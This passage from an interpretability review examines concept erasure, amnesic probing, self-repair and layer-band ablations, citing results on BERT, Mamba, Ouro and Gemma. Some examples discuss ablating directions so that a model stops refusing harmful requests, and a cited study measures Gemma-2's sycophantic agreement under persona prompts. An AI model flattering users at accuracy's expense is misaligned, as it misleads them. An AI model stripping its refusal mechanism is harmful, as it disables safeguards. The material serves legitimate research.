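The theorem is about a probe's loss and doesn't necessarily hold for its accuracy. Suppose the activations along some direction are −1, −1 and 2 for one class, and 1, 1 and −2 for the other. Both classes average zero, so logistic regression learns a weight of zero. But a threshold at zero would still label four of the six correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* makes the related point that a linear score may still rank members of two classes better than chance when the classes have equal averages.

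The guarantee also doesn't hold within subgroups. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender may be unreadable across a whole dataset of biographies but readable among the nurses alone. Suppose women score +1 and men −1 in one profession, and the reverse in another of the same size. The averages for women and men are both zero, but a model that also represents the profession could still work out the gender. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes erasure over the whole dataset from erasure within each group that matters to the task.

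### Amnesic probing with smaller erasures

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment for three of the six properties, comparing INLP with LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection takes the difference between each class's average and the average of the rest, then projects out all these directions together. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent in the intact model.

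| Property | Method | Directions removed | After erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | INLP | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | INLP | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| | LEACE | 45 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | INLP | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 |
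| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than the targeted erasure for two of the three properties, so those tests provide no evidence that BERT uses those two properties. One of them was fine-grained part of speech, for which Elazar and colleagues had found a clear effect. INLP needed 765 directions this time instead of 585, which Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute to random factors in how it trains its classifiers.

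The two smaller erasures differed clearly from their random controls for all three properties. Restoring the labels brought accuracy back to nearly 97 per cent each time, compared with 87 per cent after INLP had removed grammatical relations. After either method, a new probe's accuracy was close to or below that of always guessing the most common label.

Every version of the experiment indicates that BERT uses coarse parts of speech, but the estimates of how much vary widely. Erasing them lowered performance by 32 points in the original study, 21 in the repeat with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE. The larger drops probably include damage to unrelated information. The smaller ones may understate BERT's reliance, since LEACE doesn't remove information that only a nonlinear computation could read.

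The published figures come from a single run, although Dobrzeniecka and colleagues say that other runs gave similar results. They could not obtain the data for named entities and phrase boundaries, so they could not recheck the best-known null result from amnesic probing, that BERT barely uses phrase boundaries.

### Refitting the probe

Jiang tested the premise directly in small models trained on three tasks. In Parity, the model reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In S3, each token is one of two ways of rearranging three objects, and the model reports which of the six possible rearrangements the tokens produce together. In the bracket task, the model reports how deeply the brackets are nested, from 0 to 10.

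Jiang trained five architectures on each task: a transformer, Mamba, its successor Mamba-2, and two older recurrent networks, LSTM and GRU. Each model had four layers and a 128-dimensional residual stream. Jiang used four random seeds for each of the 15 combinations of architecture and task, for a total of 60 models. The probes predicted the same quantity the models had to output.

Deleting the probe's direction left the quantity about as readable as before in 58 of the 60 models, with a new probe scoring within 0.02 of the original. For example, the new probe for Parity in Mamba scored 0.988 and the original 0.987, and both scored 1.000 for bracket depth in the transformer. The two exceptions were Mamba models trained on Parity, and accuracy fell substantially in only one of them.

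The effect on the models' own answers varied. On the bracket task, deleting one direction removed close to a third of the transformer's accuracy, even though the new probe still decoded the depth perfectly. On Parity and S3, the loss was between 0 and 4.9 per cent. By the usual reasoning, the transformer needs its representation of bracket depth, and none of the models needs its representation of Parity.

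The Parity result is certainly wrong. In nearly every model, Parity and S3 first became readable at the last layer, and only the output step comes after that. The model has to compute its answer from that layer's activation, so the activation must contain the answer. Parity and S3 are therefore useful for checking the method, because we know the correct result in advance and deleting one direction does not give it.

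Jiang then ran INLP for up to 100 rounds, deleted the resulting subspace while the model ran, and measured the relative drop in accuracy, (intact − ablated) / (intact − chance). For example, if accuracy on Parity falls from 100 to 51 per cent and chance is 50 per cent, the relative drop is 49/50, or 0.98. The bracketed numbers in the table come from deleting random subspaces of the same dimension.

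| Task and model | Accuracy of a new probe after erasure | Drop after full erasure (random) | Drop at 32 directions (random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Parity, chance 0.50** | | | |
| Transformer | 0.66 | 0.95 (0.00) | 0.52 (0.00) |
| Mamba | 0.51 | 0.46 (0.00) | 0.37 (0.00) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.52 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.98 (0.00) |
| LSTM | 0.86 | 0.97 (0.00) | 0.45 (0.00) |
| GRU | 0.65 | 0.78 (0.02) | 0.60 (0.00) |
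| **S3, chance 0.17** | | | |
| Transformer | 0.19 | 0.97 (0.04) | 0.49 (0.00) |
| Mamba | 0.22 | 0.97 (0.01) | 0.43 (0.00) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.18 | 0.98 (0.02) | 0.73 (0.01) |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 (0.00) | 0.29 (0.00) |
| GRU | 0.35 | 0.85 (0.03) | 0.25 (0.00) |
| **Bracket depth, chance 0.09** | | | |
| Transformer | 0.31 | 0.93 (0.59) | 0.83 (0.04) |
| Mamba | 0.45 | 0.70 (0.31) | 0.56 (0.03) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.40 | 0.85 (0.35) | 0.67 (0.01) |
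| LSTM | 0.42 | 0.86 (0.63) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| GRU | 0.38 | 0.90 (0.64) | 0.73 (0.14) |

On Parity and S3, erasure lowered performance by between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations, while erasing random subspaces of the same dimension lowered it by at most 0.039. The earlier conclusion from deleting one direction was an artefact of the method.

This may add little to what was already certain. A model's output step is usually a linear classifier, perhaps with a normalisation before it, so one would expect it to fail once no linear classifier can read the answer from the last activation. The Parity and S3 results show that erasure leads to the right conclusion in cases where deleting one direction leads to the wrong one, but they are weaker evidence about how the models work.

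### How complete was the erasure?

In 12 of the 15 combinations, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 deleted directions while a new probe could still beat chance. The LSTM on Parity is the most extreme case. After Jiang deleted 100 of its 128 dimensions, a new probe still read the answer with 86 per cent accuracy, but the model had lost nearly all its performance on the task. By the logic of the refit check, this drop shows that the model was fragile to losing those directions. Jiang raises the same objection to deleting a single direction.

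The best evidence comes from Mamba-2. Erasure finished after an average of 66 directions on Parity and 77 on S3. New probes then scored within two points of chance, and the model lost 0.97 of its accuracy on Parity and 0.98 on S3. Erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 0.02.

Erasure was less complete in larger models. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, which have 768-dimensional streams, on Parity and the bracket task, and raised the limit on removed directions to 256. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance. On Parity, the average drop was 0.71 for Pythia and 0.89 for Mamba, compared with 0.02 and 0.01 for random subspaces. On the bracket task, Pythia's drop was 0.92, but removing random subspaces also caused a drop of 0.42.

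Jiang treats these figures as a lower bound on the drop that complete erasure would cause, which is reasonable if removing further directions can only do more harm. But the figures may overstate how much the model relies on the information, because part of each drop may come from damage to other things.

Jiang attributes the incomplete erasures to wider models holding the information more redundantly. The theorem about class averages suggests that the choice of directions may at least partly explain them. Parity has two classes, so removing one well-chosen direction would make it linearly unreadable at any width. S3 and bracket depth would need at most five and ten directions, again one fewer than the number of classes. Jiang did delete that many, using the probe's full set of directions, and a new probe could still read the information. But those were the probe's directions, not the differences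 between class averages. LEACE would be the natural next test.

Results often differed substantially across the four seeds. The drop for Mamba on Parity was 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.40, and the standard deviation for Pythia on Parity was 0.35. Jiang therefore draws conclusions from the whole grid rather than any one combination.

The figures for deleting one direction also need caution, because Jiang reports two sets and doesn't reconcile them. The main text gives drops on Parity of between 0 and 4.9 per cent, but an appendix gives average drops of 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer in a comparison with random directions of similar variance. If the larger figures are right, deleting one direction affected Parity more than the main comparison suggests, though the refit results would stand.

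### Does removing 100 of 128 dimensions still test a concept?

If a model fails after losing 78 per cent of a layer's dimensions, the deletion may simply have broken the layer. To check this, Jiang deletes random subspaces of the same dimension and tests whether the model still fails.

On Parity, deleting up to 100 random dimensions barely hurt the model's performance, so 28 random dimensions were enough for it to do the task. The failures after erasure must have come from which dimensions Jiang removed, not from how many.

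On the bracket task, removing that many random directions also caused losses of between 0.31 and 0.64. Models are also hard to compare when each has lost a different number of dimensions. Jiang therefore compares them with 32 directions removed from each, a quarter of the layer, because random removal starts to cause larger losses beyond that point. The transformer then lost 0.83 and the two Mamba models lost 0.56 and 0.67, while removing random directions caused losses below 0.04 in all three. Random removal still caused losses of 0.28 in the LSTM and 0.14 in the GRU, so Jiang makes a weaker claim about them.

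The smaller budget makes the drops comparable, but it also stops the erasure long before a new probe fails. The bracket result at 32 directions shows that the model depends heavily on a particular quarter of the layer, but not what would happen if bracket depth were unavailable.

Activations may vary far more along the erased directions than along random ones, and matching the number of dimensions doesn't control for this. For single directions, Jiang also compared the probe's direction with random ones of similar variance, and erasing those did almost no harm, but the random subspaces matched the erased ones only in number of dimensions.

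### The run that lost nothing

One of the four Mamba runs on Parity was an exception to the pattern. INLP finished after removing 23 directions, and a new probe scored 0.514 against a chance level of 0.5, yet the model still solved the task. Jiang identifies it as the only run in the grid with complete erasure and no drop in performance.

The ablated layer was the last one, so the model computed its correct answers from the ablated activations alone. Unless the measurement was faulty, those activations still contained the answer in a form that a linear probe could not read, so the result doesn't show that the model could do without representing Parity at that layer. The length of the activation vector may have encoded the answer. A final normalisation divides by that length, which could turn a difference in length into one that a linear output step can use.

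Jiang checked for nonlinear codes by training a small neural network as a probe on the intact activations. At the layers that mattered most, this probe beat the linear one by at most 0.75 points. The linear probe was already near 100 per cent accuracy, which left little room for improvement, so the check cannot rule out nonlinear traces after erasure. In the GloVe experiment, the linear classifier also started at 100 per cent, and a neural network still recovered gender with 85 per cent accuracy after the linear information was removed.

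Researchers have also tried to erase information encoded nonlinearly, but an erasure that stops one kind of nonlinear classifier from reading it tends not to stop another. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no method can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. They note that, in the worst case, a network could store a property in something like encrypted form, which would make finding it as hard as breaking the encryption.

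## Why can behaviour survive removal at a single layer?

Erasing a property from one layer can make it unreadable to any linear probe there, but the layer still carries the rest of the prompt's information. Later layers may be able to compute the property again from that information.

### The component as a running sum

Let c_ℓ = h_ℓ·v be the component along v after layer ℓ, at one token position. As in the earlier four-layer example, it is a running sum:

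c_(ℓ+1) = c_ℓ + v·f(h_ℓ)

Here f(h_ℓ) is the sum of what attention and the MLP add in layer ℓ+1. Projecting out v after layer ℓ sets c_ℓ to zero, but it changes the later terms only if they depended on c_ℓ.

Suppose the component along v is 4 after layer 10. Layers 11 and 12 then add 1 and 2, which they compute from other information in the stream, so the component reaches 7 in the intact model. The model shows the behaviour if the component is at least 2 after layer 12. Removing v after layer 10 leaves 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, so the behaviour continues and the delta is zero. Removing v after layers 10, 11 and 12 leaves 0, and the behaviour stops.

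Removing v only after layer 12 would also stop the behaviour, because the model in this example uses the component at that point, but researchers rarely know where a model uses it.

The result also depends on where layers 11 and 12 get their contributions from. The table shows three possibilities after removal at layer 10.

| Run | Layer 11 adds | Layer 12 adds | Component after layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
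| Intact | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Ablated, later layers use other information | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ablated, later layers use the removed component | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablated, later layers compensate | 2 | 4 | 6 |

A delta of zero fits both the second row and the last, but recording h·v after every layer in both runs would distinguish them.

### Four ways to survive

In an ordinary transformer, every later layer computes from the residual streams that leave layer ℓ. If we project v out of these streams at every token position and the behaviour survives, they must still contain enough information to produce it. This can happen in four ways, which differ in what the streams contain and how the later layers use it.

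The layer may hold a copy of the information in another direction, which the refit check can detect.

Later layers may compute the value again. In the clearest case, a new probe fails right after the projection but succeeds a few layers later, and those layers add about as much along v as they did in the intact run. The probe is needed because later layers might write the value in a different direction, and measuring h·v alone would not detect this.

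The model may have used the information before the layer where it is removed. For example, layer 8 might read that a request is harmful and write a decision to refuse in another direction, so removing harmfulness at layer 10 would be too late. Repeating the removal at earlier layers can reveal this, since the model should stop refusing when harmfulness is removed before layer 8. Attention may also have copied the information to other tokens, which can be tested by comparing removal at one token with removal at all of them. The refit check can't distinguish an earlier decision to refuse from a remaining copy of the harmfulness information, because a probe for harmfulness could use the decision as a cue.

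Finally, later parts of the network may change their output in response to the ablation and offset some of the damage, which is called self-repair. Measuring it requires comparing what each later component contributes in the intact and ablated runs.

### How much do later layers compensate?

Researchers first reported self-repair in attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Wang and colleagues (2022) found "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small that took over when other heads were removed. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with spare parts. McGrath and colleagues then found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

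An attention layer's importance can be measured by its direct effect or its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output contributes to the score of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that score changes when the layer's output is replaced and all later layers are recomputed. In one comparison, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers, which could make the total effect larger.

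The researchers used 1,209 factual prompts, such as the name of a sportsman followed by "professionally plays the sport of". They ablated a layer by replacing its output with one from another prompt. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, layer 20 increased its contribution to the answer. Late MLPs normally lowered the score of the top answer, but they lowered it less after an ablation. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score.

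The MLP response makes a null result harder to interpret. Suppose a component adds 5 to a score and a later MLP cancels this by subtracting 5. If the component is removed, the MLP no longer subtracts 5, so the total stays at 0 even though nothing has replaced the component. Its contribution never reached the output, whereas with a backup the contribution mattered and something else replaced it.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the work to individual heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. It defines self-repair as

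self-repair = (change in the correct token's score) − (change in the head's direct effect)

If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The same calculation for the last row of the running-sum table gives −1 − (−4) = 3, measured along v instead of in the output score. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, from almost none to enough to raise the score above its original value.

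Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from the final normalisation, which involves no backup at all. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream, so the normalisation divides by a smaller number S' instead of the original S. The change in score, when no other component responds, is

(S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in direct effect

With an original score of 10, a direct effect of 0.5 and S/S' = 1.02, the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalisation alone offsets almost two-fifths of the loss. Projecting out a direction shortens the activation unless the activation's component along that direction was already zero, so normalisation is likely to have a similar effect in that case.

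These experiments removed heads or whole attention layers, and McGrath and colleagues leave open whether networks also repair individual features. Self-repair is therefore a plausible explanation when behaviour survives projecting out a direction, but it has to be measured separately.

### Overdetermination

Philosophers of causation call an effect overdetermined when it has more than one sufficient cause, as when two fires reach a house together and either could have burned it down alone. The simple test for a cause is whether the effect would have happened without it. By that test, neither fire caused the destruction, which is clearly wrong. The two light switches wired in parallel have the same structure, as do two copies of a fact when either is enough for the behaviour.

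Self-repair resembles what philosophers call preemption. For example, one fire burns down a house, but a second would have started if the first had gone out. Only the first fire caused the destruction, but the house would have burned down without it. A null result therefore cannot distinguish between a direction that has no effect on the behaviour, one that contributes to it alongside another direction, and one that produces it alone but would be replaced by another if removed.

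The usual remedy is to repeat the ablation with the alternatives held fixed. If the model has two copies of the information, the test is to remove one and then check whether the behaviour depends on the other. If later components compensate for the loss, the test is to remove the direction while forcing those components to keep their outputs from the intact run. This second test measures what the direction contributes when the model runs normally, whereas a normal ablation measures whether the model can produce the behaviour without it. McGrath and colleagues raise the same ambiguity when they ask whether the original layer or the compensating parts are responsible, and they suggest approaching the question with a formal theory of actual causality.

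### Removing the backups as well

The obvious way to test whether two parts of a model can compensate for each other is to remove both. If they can, this should do more damage than the two separate removals added together. Kousar and Zia (2026) show in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* that this test needs a control. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine Mamba blocks with attention blocks. They replaced each block's output with its average and measured accuracy on 50,000 images.

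In the smallest model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. A control changed the stream at the same place and by the same distance, but with the entries of the change shuffled so that it no longer matched what the block had computed. The control did nearly the same damage. Averaged over all blocks, the difference between the two had a 90 per cent confidence interval of −0.044 to +0.016 points. In DeiT-Small, an image model with only attention blocks, removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the control, so the method can detect a difference.

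Removing all the blocks of one type together gave a very different result. For this comparison, the null shuffled every block within a stage of the network in the same way, so changes that pointed the same way before the shuffle still did afterward.

| Blocks removed together | Accuracy lost | Multiple of the separate losses | Accuracy lost with the null | Multiple for the null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
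| All six Mamba blocks | 3.9 points | 3.7 | 1.8 points | 1.6 |
| All six attention blocks | 20.6 points | 7.0 | 7.8 points | 2.5 |

The model evidently relied on information that the blocks carried together, which removing them one at a time had not revealed. But the nulls, which had nothing to do with the blocks' content, also did more damage together than separately. For pairs of neighbouring blocks, this effect accounted for most of the extra damage. Of the four pairs with the largest extra damage, only one did significantly worse than its null.

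Kousar and Zia describe the group result as compensation, by analogy with self-repair in language models. But joint removal can't show whether the remaining blocks changed their contributions after a single removal, because the same pattern would appear if several blocks always carried overlapping information and never changed after an ablation.

### A model that repeats its layers

A looped transformer runs the same layers several times, so it has repeated chances to restore something a researcher has removed. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) tested this in Ouro-2.6B, which runs a stack of 48 layers four times. The model is trained so that the state at the end of each loop can be used directly to predict the next token.

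They estimated how small changes at a given layer affect the state at the end of the same loop, averaged over 1,000 prompts, rather than fitting directions on contrasting prompts. From these estimates, they computed the direction that most increases each word's score. They then took 42 questions that the intact model had answered correctly and projected out the direction for the concept each question was about, at every token position and throughout a band of middle layers.

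A wider removal projected out the ten word directions that together best reconstructed each activation. The table gives the number of correct answers that stayed correct.

| Where they removed the directions | One direction | Ten directions |
|---|---|---|
| Loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Loop 4 only | 32 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Loops 2, 3 and 4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
| Control directions | 42 of 42 | 37 of 42 |

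The control for one direction was an unrelated word, and the control for ten was a set of random words.

Wang and Reid conclude that later loops rebuild a single missing direction but cannot rebuild the wider set. Another of their experiments supports the claim about rebuilding. They swapped one concept for another inside the model and checked whether the answer changed to match. The swap succeeded in 38 per cent of trials when made in loops 2 to 4, and in 21 per cent when made in loop 2 alone. When the swap in loop 2 alone failed, the new answer had reached a median rank of 7 among all possible tokens by the end of that loop. By loop 4 it had dropped to 44, and the original answer was first again.

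Swapping the concept only in loop 4 succeeded in 25 per cent of trials. No later loop could undo this change, so the failures need another explanation. The original answer already ranked first when loop 4 began, and the swap raised the new one only to a median rank of 11. The model had already passed the information on before the swap. Tracking both answers through the network showed that the same low success rate had different causes in different loops.

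Ouro receives the prompt only at the start, so loop 3 can work only with what loop 2 outputs. Whatever loop 3 used to rebuild the concept must have survived the projection. It could have been a second copy of the concept or just the words of the question, and a refit check after the removal would help show which.

The drop from 42 to 6 also doesn't show that Ouro stored ten copies of the concept, because the ten directions were those that best described the whole activation and could include other concepts, even the answer. Removing only the answer's direction in loops 2 to 4 left just 8 of 42 answers correct.

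In a second model, Huginn-0125, removing more directions at an early point made almost no difference. In this test, Huginn runs a core of four layers 16 times and feeds an encoded version of the prompt back in each time. Removing one direction in an earlier stretch of these repetitions preserved all 28 correct answers, and removing ten preserved 27. In the last stretch, removing one direction preserved 17 correct answers, and removing ten preserved none.

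The repeated input explains this well. When the researchers removed it from repetition 8 onwards, the answer's median rank in the model's internal state fell from 11 to 2,749 within one repetition, and soon to about 40,000, which is chance level. In a gentler test, they replaced the input with the encoding of a prompt that differed by one word. The output switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the replacement began at repetition 12. Huginn was therefore recomputing its answer from the prompt and relied little on a stored copy.

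### Strong when added, weak when removed

A direction can have a large effect when added to one layer and almost none when removed there. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) report this pattern for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, and used system prompts to give it different personas. One persona agreed in order to keep relationships warm, one to win approval and one to avoid conflict. A neutral persona was the baseline.

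For each situation, they subtracted the activation under the neutral persona from the activation under the sycophantic one. They then found the directions along which these differences varied most. Sufficiency was the share of the persona's behavioural shift that returned when they added its average difference, restricted to these directions, to a neutral run. For necessity, they projected the directions out of a run with the sycophantic persona and computed

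necessity = (KL_ablated − KL_random) / (KL_full − KL_random)

KL divergence measures how far the model's next-token probabilities differ from those of the unablated run. KL_ablated is the divergence after removing the chosen directions, KL_random after removing the same number of random directions, and KL_full after setting the whole layer's output to zero. For example, if these were 0.7, 0.1 and 10.1, necessity would be (0.7 − 0.1)/(10.1 − 0.1) = 0.06.

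| Persona's motive | Sufficiency at layer 18, 8 directions (standard deviation) | Necessity at layer 18, 32 directions | Highest necessity at any tested layer, 32 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | 0.86 (2.30) | 0.0008 | 0.063, layer 22 |
| Approval | 0.98 (0.34) | 0.0016 | 0.011, layer 26 |
| Avoiding conflict | 0.40 (2.32) | 0.0025 | 0.044, layer 26 |

Another way of choosing the directions raised the necessity score for approval to 0.068 at layer 22, so every reported necessity score was below 0.07. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model encodes the personas redundantly. They may be right, but the sufficiency results are reliable only for approval. For avoiding conflict, sufficiency fell from 1.53 with four directions to 0.40 with eight and 0.12 with 16, and the standard deviations were several times the averages.

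The experiment removed the directions only at the last token of the prompt, so attention in later layers could still retrieve the persona description from the system prompt. The model's provisional predictions under the different personas stayed nearly identical until about layer 23, which left several layers for this to happen after the removal at layer 18. This would be the natural explanation to test first. If it is correct, projecting the directions out at every position should raise necessity.

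At layer 18, it seems less likely that another direction at the same token contains a copy of the removed information. After ten directions were removed, a probe identified the three sycophantic personas correctly 41, 29 and 31 per cent of the time, which on average is about as good as guessing among the three. The layer could still contain a nonlinear copy, or a general sign of sycophancy that all three personas share.

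Jain and colleagues also cite pairs of attention heads as evidence of compensation, because removing both heads changed the predictions by much less than the sum of the separate changes. Heads that back each other up should show the opposite pattern, with little damage from removing either one and a lot from removing both. Also, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change, so two heads that never interact can have a joint effect anywhere from zero to twice the sum of their separate effects, depending on whether they push the predictions in opposite directions or the same one. The reported ratios of joint effect to sum ran from 0.16 to 1.74, all within that range.

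The necessity scale may partly explain the low scores. It measures a removal against zeroing the whole layer, which can do enormous damage, so a removal that noticeably changed the model's replies could still score 0.05. The score also covers only the first token after the prompt, and two replies can begin with the same word but differ greatly in how much they flatter the user.

### What a yes/no outcome hides

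Sometimes a behaviour seems to survive only because the measurement is too coarse. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability p, and removing a direction halves the log-odds of refusing, ln(p/(1 − p)), from 4 to 2. The probability of refusing falls only from 0.98 to 0.88.

Under greedy decoding, where the model always produces its highest-scoring token, removing the direction at one layer can lower the probability of a refusal without changing the output. If the probability of "Sorry" falls from 0.98 to 0.88, the model still picks it over "Sure", so a researcher who counts refusals measures no change.

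| Log-odds of refusing | Probability of refusing | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.98 | refuse |
| 2 | 0.88 | refuse |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | refuse |
| −0.5 | 0.38 | comply |

Removing one direction in loop 2 of Ouro left 42 answers unchanged, but the model may have become less certain of them.

A threshold can also make two independent contributions look like backups for each other. Suppose the log-odds of refusal start at 3, and removing v at either of two layers lowers them by 2. Removing v at one layer leaves 1, so the model still refuses. Removing it at both leaves −1, so the model complies. A count of refusals would change only when v is removed at both layers, just as it would if the layers held redundant copies. But the two effects add on the log-odds scale, and neither layer has compensated for the other.

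Measuring log-odds, or the margin between two answers, avoids both problems, but confidence and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Kousar and Zia found that removing one of MambaVision's last attention blocks raised the average probability of the correct class while lowering accuracy.

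## What does removal over a band of layers show?

If later layers can write a removed component back, an experimenter can remove it after each of several consecutive layers. Suppose that projecting out v at layer 20 changes nothing, but projecting it out at layers 16 to 24 stops the behaviour. The band may have removed spare copies that the single projection missed. But the result would look the same if removing v at layer 24 alone were enough, or if the nine projections had damaged the model more generally. A few extra runs on the same prompts can distinguish these explanations.

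### Designing the band test

The most useful extra run removes v only at the band's last layer. If v is the same at every layer, the stream leaving layer 24 has no component along v in either this run or the band run. Any later difference between the runs must come from how layers 17 to 24 used the component before it was removed, such as to write a decision in another direction. If removal at layer 24 alone has the same effect as removal over the band, the other eight projections had no measurable additional effect.

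Extending the band at each end tests something different. Extending it from 16–24 to 16–25 also removes whatever layer 25 writes along v, so if the effect grows, layer 25 was probably writing the component back in. Extending it to 15–24 instead stops layer 16 from reading the component but doesn't change the band's output along v, so if the effect grows, layer 16 was probably turning the component into output along other directions. If both ends are extended at once, a larger effect could have either cause.

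A researcher can also shift a band of fixed width through the network. The number of projections then stays the same, so general damage should vary less than when the band widens. If several overlapping bands have a large effect, it makes sense to examine the layers they share.

Leaving one layer out of the projection shows what that layer can do without the others in the band. Suppose the projection runs after every layer from 16 to 24 except layer 20. The residual stream entering layer 20 has no component along v, so any component leaving it was written by layer 20. Only layer 21 reads this component before the next projection removes it. If the behaviour returns, layer 20's write was enough to support it.

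The random control has to cover the same layers and token positions, because damage can build up with each projection. Even then, the two interventions may remove very different amounts. The first projection removes everything that earlier layers have accumulated along a direction, and each later one removes only what the latest layer has added. If later layers keep adding v back, the projections will remove more along v than along a random direction. Recording the length removed at every layer in both runs shows the size of this difference.

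### The interaction and its sign

Let E(S) be the amount of behaviour lost after removing v at the layers in S, which is the delta with its sign reversed. The interaction of a band B is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(B) = E(B) − Σ E({ℓ}), summed over the layers ℓ in B

The two light switches from earlier give the extreme cases. In the table, 100 means the lamp is on and 0 means it is off.

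| How two parts combine | Loss from removing one | Loss from removing both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parallel (either is enough) | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| In series (both are needed) | 100 | 100 | −100 |
| Each supplies half the light | 50 | 100 | 0 |

Interchangeable copies therefore make the joint effect larger than the sum, and a serial chain makes it smaller.

Removing several heads together can do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, as the backup heads in GPT-2 Small show. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", and three attention heads are mainly responsible for producing that name. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three lowers the margin between the right and the wrong name by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight known backup heads make up for most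 of the loss. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

Gong and colleagues also use the interaction to find backup heads. They measure the damage from removing each head in the intact model, measure it again after removing the three main heads, and rank the heads by the increase. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen non-backup 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best ranking based on the intact model alone. The figure fell to 40 per cent when they first removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, so the ranking depended on which heads were missing, not on how badly the model was disrupted. Similarly, comparing removal over a full band with removal over all but one of its layers shows how much that layer's removal adds when v is already missing from the rest of the band.

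The signs swap in experiments that restore parts instead of removing them. If either of two parts is enough, restoring one to a damaged model brings back everything and restoring the second adds nothing, so the interaction is negative. If both are needed, restoring only one does nothing, so the interaction is positive.

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compared restoring layers together with restoring them separately in GPT-2 XL. The researchers damaged factual prompts with noise, then copied MLP outputs from the undamaged run back in. Restoring 3, 5 or 10 neighbouring layers together had a peak effect 1.40, 1.75 or 1.59 times the sum of the separate effects, respectively. They suggest two explanations, neither of which involves backups: the layers may work jointly, or restoring a window may keep damaged information from entering between its layers.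 They advise trying single layers first, and using windows only when single layers have small effects. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) followed this advice and used only small windows, because larger ones might inflate the result.

### Why projections on the stream overlap

An interaction of zero indicates independence only if the single removals take away different things, and projections on the residual stream usually overlap in what they remove. In the running-sum example, the component along v was 4 after layer 10, and layers 11 and 12 added 1 and 2. Suppose that the strength of the behaviour equals the component after layer 12, and that each layer adds the same amount whatever is removed.

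| v removed after | Component after layer 12 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| no layer | 7 | 0 |
| layer 10 | 3 | 4 |
| layer 11 | 2 | 5 |
| layer 12 | 0 | 7 |
| layers 10, 11 and 12 | 0 | 7 |

The single losses add up to 16 and the joint loss is 7, so the interaction is −9, even though no layer in the example compensates for or depends on another. The sum is too large because the 4 units present after layer 10 pass through all three points and are therefore counted three times. Projecting v out of what each layer adds, rather than out of the whole stream, would avoid this.

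A limit on the behaviour can also make the interaction (the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects) negative. Suppose a model refuses 97 of 100 prompts, and removing the direction at either of two layers alone stops 60 of those refusals. The separate effects sum to 120, but removal at both layers can stop at most 97 refusals, so the interaction is −23 or lower, whatever the mechanism.

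A negative interaction is therefore the normal result for projections on the residual stream, and it is weak evidence about mechanism. A positive interaction is more informative because it appears despite the overlap, but a yes/no outcome with a threshold can also produce one.

### The jet-tagger table

Some papers interpret the sign the opposite way. In *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Rai and Ganguly (2026) studied a small transformer that distinguishes jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions, that began with a top quark from those that began with lighter quarks or gluons. Rai and Ganguly set attention heads to zero, alone and in pairs, and measured how far the model's score for "top quark" fell on real top jets. For two heads in the first layer, the joint effect was 0.732 and the sum of the single effects was 2.244. They say the difference of −1.512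 indicates redundancy, because each head partly compensates when the other is missing.

Compensation would make the interaction positive, not negative. The effects of removing single heads follow from the sums that Rai and Ganguly report for different pairs. If a and b are the effects of the two first-layer heads and c is the effect of a third head, then a + b = 2.244, a + c = 2.250 and b + c = 1.469, which gives a = 1.51 and b = 0.73. So removing the first head alone had an effect of 1.51, and removing the second as well reduced the effect to 0.73.

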